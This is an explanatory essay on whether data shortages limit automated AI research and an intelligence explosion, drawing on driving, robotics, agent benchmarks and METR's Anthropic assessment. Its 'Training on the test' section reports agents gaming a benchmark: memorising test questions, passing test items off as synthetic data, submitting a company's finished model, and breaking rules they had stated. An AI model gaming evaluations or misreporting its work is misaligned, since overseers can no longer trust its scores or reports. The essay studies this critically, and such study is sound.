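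More thinking clearly helped, though OpenAI did not hold everything else fixed. It was still training the model and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. People also steered the work. They chose the problem after hearing a rumour that others had solved a problem of this kind, told separate groups of agents to try to prove or disprove smoothness, and had another AI tool pass the most useful ideas between them.

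### What the agents inherited

The central idea came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Starting with Martínez-Zoroa's doctoral thesis in 2021, they developed a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, or layers, into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. But the outside force became irregular when they combined the layers, and the prize problem requires a smooth force. The agents had to remove that defect, and could read a stored copy of the internet while they worked.

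Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had started using the same approach about a year earlier, with help from language models. Scientific American reports that their progress was slow until mid-August 2026, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from this unpublished work, some of which used OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that anyone there saw it, but can't rule out that anonymized records of that use helped improve its models.

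Unlike AlphaZero, which could discard what people knew about chess strategy, OpenAI's agents started from centuries of mathematics and a recent human idea that had already come close. Their result shows that agents can, with a great deal of thinking, finish in days what specialists had not managed in several years. It is weaker evidence that the agents would have found the approach themselves, though they might have with more time.

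### Millions of miles and rare crashes

A self-driving car can't learn from millions of crashes as AlphaZero learned from millions of lost games. In early 2023, Waymo (2023) reported that its cars had driven tens of millions of miles on public roads over the previous decade, but only about one million of them without a person in the car to take over. Waymo says the driverless total was over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026.

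Most of the driverless miles therefore came after the cars were good enough to drive alone, and largely because they were. This makes the 270 million miles a poor estimate of how much driving the system needed to learn, and the earlier tens of millions a better one.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a teenager needs at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo or Tesla, even counting 16 years of growing up as practice. That ratio seems too high for Waymo's road driving alone. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 20 to 90 million road miles would take 0.8 to 3.6 million hours, or about 9 to 39 times as long. The gap reaches Patel's range if one includes Waymo's simulated driving, or if one counts only the 20 hours a teenager spends behind the wheel.

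A method that learned as efficiently as a teenager could do without much of that driving, but developers would still have to find out whether the car is safe. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over the 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 such crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would have two or three such crashes a week, counting them regardless of who was at fault.

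Rarer events take much longer to measure. Suppose that human drivers cause a certain kind of crash once every 100 million miles. A new version of the software that was no better than they are would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one. To be 95% confident of an improvement, Waymo would need to drive that far without such a crash, which would take 75 weeks at that rate. Each major change to the software would in principle restart the count, although evidence from earlier versions and from less serious crashes can reduce the miles needed.

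### Why driving took decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite self-driving as evidence against rapid self-improvement. According to Transformer's summary of their argument, developers followed a loop much like AlphaZero's, in which each version's driving supplied data for the next. The process took decades, rather than hours as with AlphaZero, because safety and practical considerations limited the speed of each round. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also distinguishes inventing a method from later building products and getting people to use them, and argues that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous.

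The argument explains why a car company can't release 5,000 untested cars and let them learn, but it probably overstates how much safety contributed to the decades that self-driving cars have taken to develop. Image recognition didn't improve sharply until 2012, so early developers were also waiting for software that could reliably tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. Automated researchers might have developed that software sooner.

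A larger fleet also covers the same distance in less time. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo could now repeat its first tens of millions of road miles in five weeks to six months. It could not safely have started with that many cars, because each expansion depended on evidence from the smaller fleet.

Simulation can supply some of the data that self-driving cars need. By 2023 Waymo had driven tens of billions of simulated miles, about a thousand for each mile on the road. A simulator can repeat a dangerous moment, such as a cyclist swerving into traffic, with thousands of small changes and no risk. But somebody has to know that the danger exists, and the simulated cyclist has to behave like a real one. Waymo still needed road trials, though we can't tell from the mileage totals how much each kind of mile improved the driving.

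Waymo's safety figures give a rough idea of how much additional driving has improved safety. After 170 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. After 270 million miles, the reductions were 82% and 95%. The extra 100 million miles made no visible difference to the overall rate of injury crashes, perhaps because other drivers cause many of those that remain. Serious crashes seem to have become rarer, but they are so few that chance or a change in the comparison with human drivers could explain the difference. The figures also cover all driving since driverless service began, so they respond slowly to recent improvements.

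### Robots and the shortage of demonstrations

People had collected large amounts of text, photographs and recorded speech for other reasons before anyone trained a model on them. But hardly anyone records the forces and joint positions involved in tasks such as folding a shirt. Robot developers therefore collect this data by paying people to operate robots by remote control.

Williams (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* how Google first turned such recordings into a general controller. In 2022 its researchers used a language model to break a job like cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software still had to move the arm, which proved harder. The next year, they took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA). It takes an instruction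 and a camera image and produces numbers that set the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Its largest version could give only one to three commands a second.

Patel says that developers have since collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but that robots still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so the hardware can do much more than current models can make it do.

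About 500 people could record a million hours of demonstrations in a year. Ten million hours would take 5,000 people, which a large company could afford. Covering the enormous variety of objects in homes and workplaces may be harder than collecting enough hours.

### The robot results of autumn 2026

Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action (VLA) model in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable VLA. Among the results listed in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 智东西, success rose from an earlier model's 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at moving a hanging cup to a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

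Google DeepMind also tested the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while another model kept track of the job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, although 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line.

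If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot that handled one a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. That may be acceptable if someone nearby can correct them, but not if each mistake stops the line. The task is much narrower than housework, but it demands more flexibility than most factory robots have. A typical factory robot, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, is an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

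New robots may not need large new datasets either. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that a smaller model that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. As with neglected languages, a model that has already learned from a lot of related data needs much less of the new kind.

General language models have made faster progress at controlling robots than the shortage of demonstrations would suggest. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra could specify exact gripper positions itself and briefly ranked above specialized robot models on one test. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave such models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra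 succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, and the next-best model, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43.

Success depended heavily on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Another simulated test found a similar pattern. General models did better than a specialized robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to the Chinese report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* from 新智元. In one case, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it correctly after being told to hold the handles. Without that hint, learning the correct grip might have taken many demonstrations,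 but someone had to know what hint to give.

Reasoning and knowledge from text can therefore make up for part of the missing robot data. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) took this further by connecting a general model to a memory of the room and a small library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. A real humanoid robot then tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without any training data from it. However, the skills in the library still had to be developed beforehand, and the researchers demonstrated only two jobs.

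Thinking also slows a robot down. GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds before each movement, which Williams considers too slow for most robot work. Williams expects such models to be useful sooner for building simulations and generating data to train smaller, faster models.

### Thinking time and feedback time

All these fields improve in rounds. Someone devises a change, tries it, and uses the result to devise the next one. The time for one round is

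round time = thinking time + feedback time

By Amdahl's law, faster thinking helps only until feedback takes up most of the round. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the feedback time, so the greatest possible speed-up is

1 + thinking time / feedback time

Suppose a researcher needs a week to devise a change to either a chess program or a self-driving car. Testing the change could take a four-second game for the chess program, but would take a four-week road trial for the car.

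| | Chess program | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Round with human thinking | 1 week and 4 seconds | 5 weeks |
| Round with thinking 1,000 times faster | About 10 minutes | 4 weeks and 10 minutes |
| Speed-up | About 990 times | 1.25 times |
| Greatest possible speed-up | About 150,000 times | 1.25 times |

Judging a change to a chess program takes many games, but thousands can run at the same time, so with enough chips the feedback still takes only seconds.

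Better thinking can also reduce the number of rounds. Suppose the car would take human researchers 50 rounds, or 250 weeks. Automated researchers who only thought faster would finish in about 200 weeks. If they also used simulation to reject bad ideas and needed only 25 road trials, they would finish in about 100 weeks. To finish in ten weeks, they would have to succeed within two or three trials.

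The feedback time isn't fixed either. At Waymo's current rate, a four-week trial covers 16 million miles, and ten times as many cars would cover the same distance in under three days. Waymo could add those cars with more money and permission to operate, without any extra thinking. But more cars wouldn't speed up some results, such as how a sensor performs after a winter of salt and ice.

### Where AI research falls

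Most experiments in AI research run on computers, like computer chess games, but they take much longer than a game. In the Hugging Face project, in which an AI agent chose training data for a small model, each training run took about 38 hours. If people spent a week thinking before each run, replacing them with an infinitely fast thinker would make each round about 5.4 times as fast (1 + 168/38). If testing each idea instead required a three-month training run of a large model, each round would be only about 1.08 times as fast.

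Researchers avoid the second situation by testing most ideas on small models. Small tests fail for methods whose advantage appears only at scale, as the transformer's largely did. Researchers can also learn from a large run before it ends. OpenAI began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on August 28, and by September 1 its results were good enough for OpenAI to try it on the most famous open problems in mathematics. If an idea takes a week of thinking and four days of training are enough to judge it, even instant thinking would speed up the work by at most 2.75 times.

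More chips can shorten the wait further, within limits. AlphaZero's games could run side by side because none had to wait for another to finish. Training a network is harder to divide because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the one before. Automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would also compete for them, so a thousand good ideas might spend most of their time waiting to be tested.

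AI research has an advantage over driving because its progress can shorten later experiments, whereas a better driving program doesn't shorten road trials. If researchers find a method that needs half the compute, the 38-hour experiment takes 19 hours, and every later experiment of that kind is faster too. But developers often use the saved compute to train larger models, and then the runs take as long as before.

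The advantage also depends on having a test that a computer can run. Researchers can use Lean to test whether a new training method improves a model's proofs. Testing whether a method makes a model better at managing a company might take a year of real decisions, even if training the model took only a day.

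## AI agents that do AI research and prepare data

AI agents now do part of AI research, so experimenters can measure what automated researchers achieve rather than guess from the history of translation, speech and driving. They can also test Ryan Greenblatt's remark in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that automated researchers could find better training text by experiment. In several experiments in 2026, experimenters gave agents a model, some chips and access to data, and compared the agents' results with people's.

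### Choosing examples for a fixed model

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Curation-Bench, a test in which an agent can change only the training data. In the main task, the agent picks 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000, most of which pair a picture with questions and answers about it. A fixed program trains a seven-billion-parameter model on the selection and returns the model's scores on eight tests. The agent then revises its selection, and gets ten attempts in all. Before each training run, another program rejects any selection that overlaps too much with the test questions.

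| Training examples | Average score | Share of the gain from using all the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 0% |
| 10,000 at random, average of ten draws | 31.9 | 37% |
| 10,000 at random, best of ten draws | 32.5 | 45% |
| 10,000 chosen by Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 48% |
| 10,000 chosen by GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 54% |
| 10,000 chosen by the better of two published methods | 33.3 | 54% |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 59% |
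| All 665,000 | 37.1 | 100% |

The best agent scored 0.4 points higher than the better human-designed method. That lead is too small to mean much, because an agent's result is the best of its ten attempts, and the same eight tests both guided the attempts and provided the final score. Luck alone can add more than 0.4 points. For example, the best of ten random selections beat the average one by 0.6. The safer conclusion is that the better agents matched the published methods within ten attempts.

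The agents also did well in a second setting, the smallest scale of the DataComp contest, where the task is to filter pictures and captions from the web. Claude clearly beat the strongest filter that Kang and colleagues used for comparison, which keeps the 30% of pairs whose picture and caption match best.

Kang and colleagues also let the agents continue past ten attempts, and the average result kept improving up to 50 attempts, with no clear sign of levelling off. Every attempt includes a training run, so the agents were using compute to get more out of a fixed stock of data. Greenblatt had this kind of progress in mind, though these experiments used small models.

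### Why the agents did no better

The agents were much better at running experiments than at deciding what to try. Of more than 500 attempts, fewer than ten crashed because of the agents' own mistakes.

In one session, Claude's first attempt balanced the picture sources, added more pictures containing writing, and left out examples without pictures. It scored 33.06. The other nine attempts mostly adjusted how many examples came from each source, and the best of them scored 33.74. Only two of the ten attempts introduced a new type of selection rule. Many of the agents' stated reasons were vague, such as wanting more diversity, and Kang and colleagues call this "vibe optimization".

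Kang and colleagues tested whether the agents just didn't know better methods by giving some of them a list of possible strategies and others notes on published papers. The agents still mostly made small adjustments. The researchers then required that every attempt cite a published method, implement it and adapt it to the task. Under this rule, an agent combined two ideas by itself. It chose the examples on which the model made the largest errors, then removed those that looked like noise. Its selection beat the published methods with a tenth as many examples.

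This result helps to separate the possible causes. The agents already had access to the relevant papers, and the data, training method and number of chips stayed the same. Only the way they chose their next experiment changed. People had to write the rule for choosing, but only once, and it is easy to reuse. Its underlying ideas also came from human research, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can invent a good selection method without precedent.

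Earlier agents also had trouble reproducing new methods. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) cites a 2025 test in which agents tried to match people's improvements to the training speed of a small GPT-2 model. With hints, the best agents recovered 46% of the human speed-up. That figure is probably out of date, because OpenAI's agents have since proved the Navier–Stokes result. But people chose a well-defined question for those agents, while an AI researcher often has to decide which question is worth a training run.

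### Post-training a model in ten hours

Rank and colleagues gave agents more freedom. Each agent received a small model that had only been pretrained, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics chip. The agent had no starter code or training data, so it had to find or write the data, choose a training method and submit a finished model. The experiment used four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests. Renting the chip cost up to $30 per attempt.

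The table compares the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, with the companies' own finished versions of the same models. It also shows how the untrained models did with and without a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by the best agent | Companies' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
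| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent roughly tripled the average score, but this overstates how much it taught the models. An untrained model often fails because it doesn't give its answer in the required format. Putting a few examples in the prompt fixes much of that and raises the average to 18.1 without any training. Compared with the scores from prompting with examples, the agent made a large difference only in function calling (turning a request into a correctly written command for another program).

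Agents sometimes beat companies at training a model for one narrow skill. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% in function calling, while Google's own version scores 67%. The comparison favours the agent, because Google wanted a model that does many things well. But the result still shows that an agent can find suitable data for a specific, easily tested skill in a few hours.

The companies' versions also took thousands of hours of chip time, so compute explains part of the gap between 23.2 and 51.1. But compute wasn't the only limit. Many agents stopped after two or three hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved little after the fifth hour. More reasoning raised the score of GPT-5.3 Codex from 13.8 to 17.8 but lowered that of GPT-5.1 Codex Max from 19.7 to 17.2. Rank and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 Codex Max filled its memory with its own reasoning and had to compress it more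 often.

A record of Claude Opus 4.5 working on the programming test shows that it found usable data quickly but wasted hours because it misjudged how long training would take. It found a public collection of programming exercises, filtered out any that resembled the test, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The run timed out almost six hours later, only 38% complete. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the set to 20,000 examples and scored 28.7%, then trained on 30,000 and scored 37.3%.

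Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results from November for one base model of three to four billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's average score from 4.5 to 36.5. The official version scored 44.8, so the agent achieved 79% of the official developers' gain. The best agent in March had achieved 36%, although that figure is an average over four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one in function calling and came close in science and health advice. It was furthest behind in creative writing, where it scored 13.6 against 49.2. Claude Opus 4.8's version scored 37.2 in creative writing but did worse overall.

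Researchers have also improved the results by organizing the agents' work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems. DataMaster records the ways an agent has tried to prepare data and passes on what worked. ANDES writes new training data based on reports of a model's weaknesses. RSI-Dojo itself generates post-training tasks in bulk, and developers can train later agents on records of earlier agents' attempts at them. A computer can score these attempts, so the experience an AI researcher needs may be easier to produce than what a lawyer needs.

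### Training on the test

PostTrainBench forbids training on the test questions, which is the simplest way to raise a test score. A language model checks each run for violations. If it finds one, the run gets the untrained model's score.

Agents usually knew the rule and often repeated it to themselves, but many broke it. In one group, the checker flagged 23 cases across five agents. One agent, MiniMax M2.5, loaded all 448 questions from the science test and repeated them ten times so that the model it was training would memorize them. Others copied test questions into their scripts and described them as synthetic examples. After repeatedly failing to train one model, Kimi K2.5 submitted the company's finished version.

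Some cases were harder to classify. The function-calling test has a portion labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used it without identifying the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 checked which test questions its model had failed and wrote training data to target those failures. This is good practice with questions from an earlier test, but doing it with the questions used for scoring makes the score meaningless.

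Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score and also the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it copied functions from the test and changed only their names. Eight of the 12 flags involved the programming test, so the penalty probably lowered its score there. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall with no flags, which suggests that an agent can do well at the task without cheating.

Long sessions made it harder for agents to follow the rules. Two and a half hours into one session, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with another OpenAI model. At about the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it used one to generate the data. By then the instruction was probably no longer in its working memory.

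This kind of cheating wastes experiments in automated research. If an agent chooses data that contains the test, the next agent learns the wrong lesson about which data works. Curation-Bench avoids much of the problem by checking every selection before training, but its program looks for exact matches and long shared passages, so it would probably miss questions that an agent had reworded. A person or another model still has to keep tests that the agents have not seen.

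### Faster progress at Anthropic

Benchmarks like these use small models, short deadlines and clear scores. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that such benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated in practice. The best public evidence from inside a company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Over 11 weeks, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

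METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on an index that combines many tests have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely adapted to benchmarks than other companies' models.

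METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The size of the effect surprised even some people who expect rapid automation. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

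### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must have multiplied researchers' output by much more than two if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows through more training compute and better software. Suppose each used to multiply it by 4 a year, or by 16 together. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of 16², or 256, a year. If training compute still contributes a factor of 4, software has to contribute 64, or 4³, so software progress must be three times as fast as before. Cotra's own range is two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

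Software progress also needs compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally, so with fixed compute the pace grows with the square root of the work. Making progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about twelve.

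Kwa (2026) makes a more cautious estimate from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't contradict Cotra. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute the assumptions.

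If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times as productive has only doubled the overall pace. That fits the view that thinking is one input among several, but it isn't independent evidence for it, because Cotra calculated the tenfold figure from an assumption about how much the other inputs matter.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% gives AI too much credit. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

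software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable because there are more good ideas to test. A sensible company would therefore expand both labour and experimental compute. If AI multiplies labour by ten and the company also multiplies experimental compute by ten, labour contributes a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5, and compute contributes a factor of about 2.8. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI's contribution to labour and 36% for compute.

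METR's statement about training compute doesn't rebut this argument, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. But Tadepalli infers how much Anthropic must have expanded its experiments from how much it would have been sensible to expand them, and chips may have been too scarce or expensive for such a large expansion. If so, AI's share would be higher.

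### What the assessment reveals about data

Neither formula treats data as a separate input. If Anthropic also bought many more expert-made tasks over the same period, part of the gain came from the experts' work, for the same reason that part may have come from the chips.

According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), the number of useful environments was limiting reinforcement learning in May 2025, and AI companies were quickly adding more. Progress began to accelerate a few months later. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and a larger supply of environments could have been one of them. But AI agents could have been partly responsible for that larger supply, since they were helping to build environments by then.

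METR may know whether agents helped mainly by finding better data, by improving training methods or by getting the same experiments done sooner. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic showed METR figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each area. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny notes that the public version doesn't break down the speed-up, or AI's share of it, by stage of training. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the three mattered most.

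The results are also weak evidence about skills for which data is hard to get. Developers can most easily build environments and graders for well-specified tasks, so a shortage of data should matter least for those tasks. A company could double its progress on them while improving no faster at negotiation or management.

METR looked for limits and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This counts against the idea that data is about to stop progress on well-specified tasks, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because the supporting analysis is missing. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though some of Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this might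 soon change. For now, the speed-up comes from people and AI working together, and people may be supplying much of the judgement that agents lacked in Curation-Bench.

### Longer queues for testing

When AI makes ideas easier to generate, more of them have to wait to be tested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, an essay on AI agents, describes validation as a new bottleneck in science. Agents may also be able to help with testing in some fields, because some scientific work already runs on code and large databases.

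Research can speed up even as the list of untested ideas grows. A laboratory that used to test ten of its twenty ideas, and now tests the best fifteen of a hundred, is making faster progress, although its backlog has grown from ten ideas to 85.

An AI company can shorten its queue of experiments with more chips or with tests that use less compute. But if its agents propose ten times as many experiments, it also has to choose among them more carefully. Agents that mostly suggest small changes to the previous experiment would fill the queue without producing much new knowledge.

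### Which data work agents can take over

Agents can already search for public datasets, write filters, adjust data mixtures, remove duplicates of test questions and produce examples for skills that a computer can score. They do this about as well as published methods, and in hours rather than weeks. Greenblatt's remark fits this kind of work well, and the main limit is compute, because testing each idea takes at least a small training run. Agents also do much of the work of building environments, and models do most of the labelling of everyday images.

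Agents are less reliable at deciding which kind of data to try next, estimating how long a training run will take, and keeping test data out of the training data. They have also had trouble finding data that improves qualities such as good writing. Most of these weaknesses look temporary. A simple rule made agents explore more widely, scores on PostTrainBench rose quickly within a year, and future agents can practise on automatically generated research tasks. Cheating on tests may be more persistent, because an agent that understands a test better also has more ways to exploit it.

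The experiments provide no evidence about obtaining data that hasn't yet been created or made public. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), for example, agents have to improve a model in several fields at once, using only data from Hugging Face's public library. No agent had to persuade a hospital to share its records, find speakers of an unwritten language or wait through a winter to see how a sensor wore out. An agent could draft the request to the hospital in seconds, but the hospital's lawyers might take months to answer it.

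## What a data limit would do to an intelligence explosion

The claim that data will hold back automated AI research can mean three things, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two. A shortage of data could delay the start of an intelligence explosion, because AI systems can't take over AI research until they have learned to do it. It could slow the explosion once it began. Or it could confine the explosion to AI research, producing systems that are superhuman at improving AI but can't run a hospital.

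Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in detail in September 2026 that data won't prevent an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks data might significantly delay the start, expects it to slow the explosion somewhat, and doubts that it would limit the results to AI research for long. Davidson defended this view again in November in the Forethought podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Tom Reed had argued in May that AIs confined to a data centre would not become good at most other work, however well they did AI research.

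### What could delay the start

Davidson places the start of an intelligence explosion at the point where an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. AIs could reach that point while still doing some parts of the job badly, because they would be faster and far more numerous than the humans.

AIs have plenty of code to learn from, but few records of good research judgement, such as deciding which experiment to use the chips for. If practice at one research task does little to improve performance on others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build RL environments for most parts of the work. The agents in Curation-Bench seemed to lack research judgement, but a written rule for choosing the next experiment helped, so some of it may be easy to supply.

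Reed expects a longer delay. Reed told Transformer that AI research also involves coordinating dozens of lines of work, running computing clusters the size of small cities and making the chips inside them. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings to begin training, the first attempt would fail, and many such setbacks could add several years. But a software intelligence explosion assumes a roughly fixed stock of chips, so it could begin without AIs learning chipmaking. AI companies already employ people with most of the other skills.

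By Amdahl's law, how much the missing skills matter depends on their share of the work. Suppose that 30% of the time in a research project goes on things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experts to write and check training tasks, and that AI does everything else 100 times faster. The project then takes

0.30 + 0.70 / 100 = 0.307

of its former time, which makes it about 3.3 times as fast. Now suppose AI learns to do five-sixths of the slow work as well, also 100 times faster, so that only 5% of the original time can't be shortened. The project takes

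0.05 + 0.95 / 100 = 0.0595

of its former time and is about 17 times as fast. Once AI is fast, learning to do more of the work helps far more than doing the same work faster.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds an economic model that separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. In the model, better efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. When the model's uncertain inputs vary at random within plausible ranges, an explosion follows in 49% of the simulations. That figure mainly reflects how little anyone knows about the inputs.

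Davidson roughly estimates the speed-up at parity in a footnote to the Forethought essay. AIs and people together might do ten times as much thinking as the people did alone, which would make software progress about three times as fast and AI progress overall about twice as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already about twice as fast, but it covers only well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence that parity has arrived. Salvaggio (2026) also points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment.

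### Running out of human-made data

Once an explosion had begun, Davidson expects two problems with data to slow it down.

People can supply data only up to a certain quality. Filtering out bad web pages and having experts record how to design experiments both use knowledge that people already have. Davidson thinks a large part of past software progress may have come from getting more of this knowledge into the training data. AIs that are better than the best people can't learn much more that way, so they would have to make better examples themselves. Forecasts that assume past progress will continue may therefore be too optimistic.

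AIs can make data above the ceiling when they can improve on their own first answers, as AlphaZero did in chess. People can also set problems they couldn't solve but whose answers they can check. Davidson expects AIs to combine these approaches by thinking for a long time about each example and training their successors on the results. This takes compute, and it works only where there is a way to tell better answers from worse ones. AI research partly meets that condition, because experiments can test whether a new method works.

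The ceiling may have little effect. Companies have been buying data from top professionals for some time, so in many fields the data is already close to the ceiling. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, passing the ceiling may not slow it much either. Davidson also considers whether data might get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Past progress would then already include a slowdown every year, and those slowdowns would end once AIs passed the ceiling. Davidson thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, because creating new knowledge is a different job from collecting what people already know.

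The other problem is that AIs will invent techniques that nobody has written about. Current models understand the transformer because they have read millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. An equally important technique invented by an AI would come with only a few write-ups. A good human researcher could learn it from those, but today's models need far more text than a person does. AIs that match people at today's research could therefore fall behind again after changing the field. Davidson calls this problem the "paradigm tax".

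AIs could write the missing tutorials and programs themselves, though this would use some compute. They might not need millions of examples, since models learned to translate some of the Kalamang language mostly from the example sentences in one book. An AI that had just invented a technique could produce examples by using it, then run the code to see which ones worked.

A reader of Davidson's essay raised a more serious objection. Good judgement about research goes out of date as the field changes, so keeping it requires learning quickly from little experience. If AIs can't do that, an explosion might not be able to start until they learn as efficiently as people. The paradigm tax would then delay the start instead of slowing an explosion already under way. Davidson assumes that AIs would manage at first by checking constantly, thinking a lot, and leaving the parts of the job with the least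 data to people.

Davidson would be surprised if the two problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this judgement isn't based on a calculation. The argument that progress would still accelerate depends on how the delay changes from one step to the next, rather than on the exact number.

### Which delays stop the acceleration

Suppose AI improves in equal steps, such as tenfold gains in compute efficiency. Without a data problem, the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes two-thirds as long as the last. The table shows the length of each step in months under three kinds of delay.

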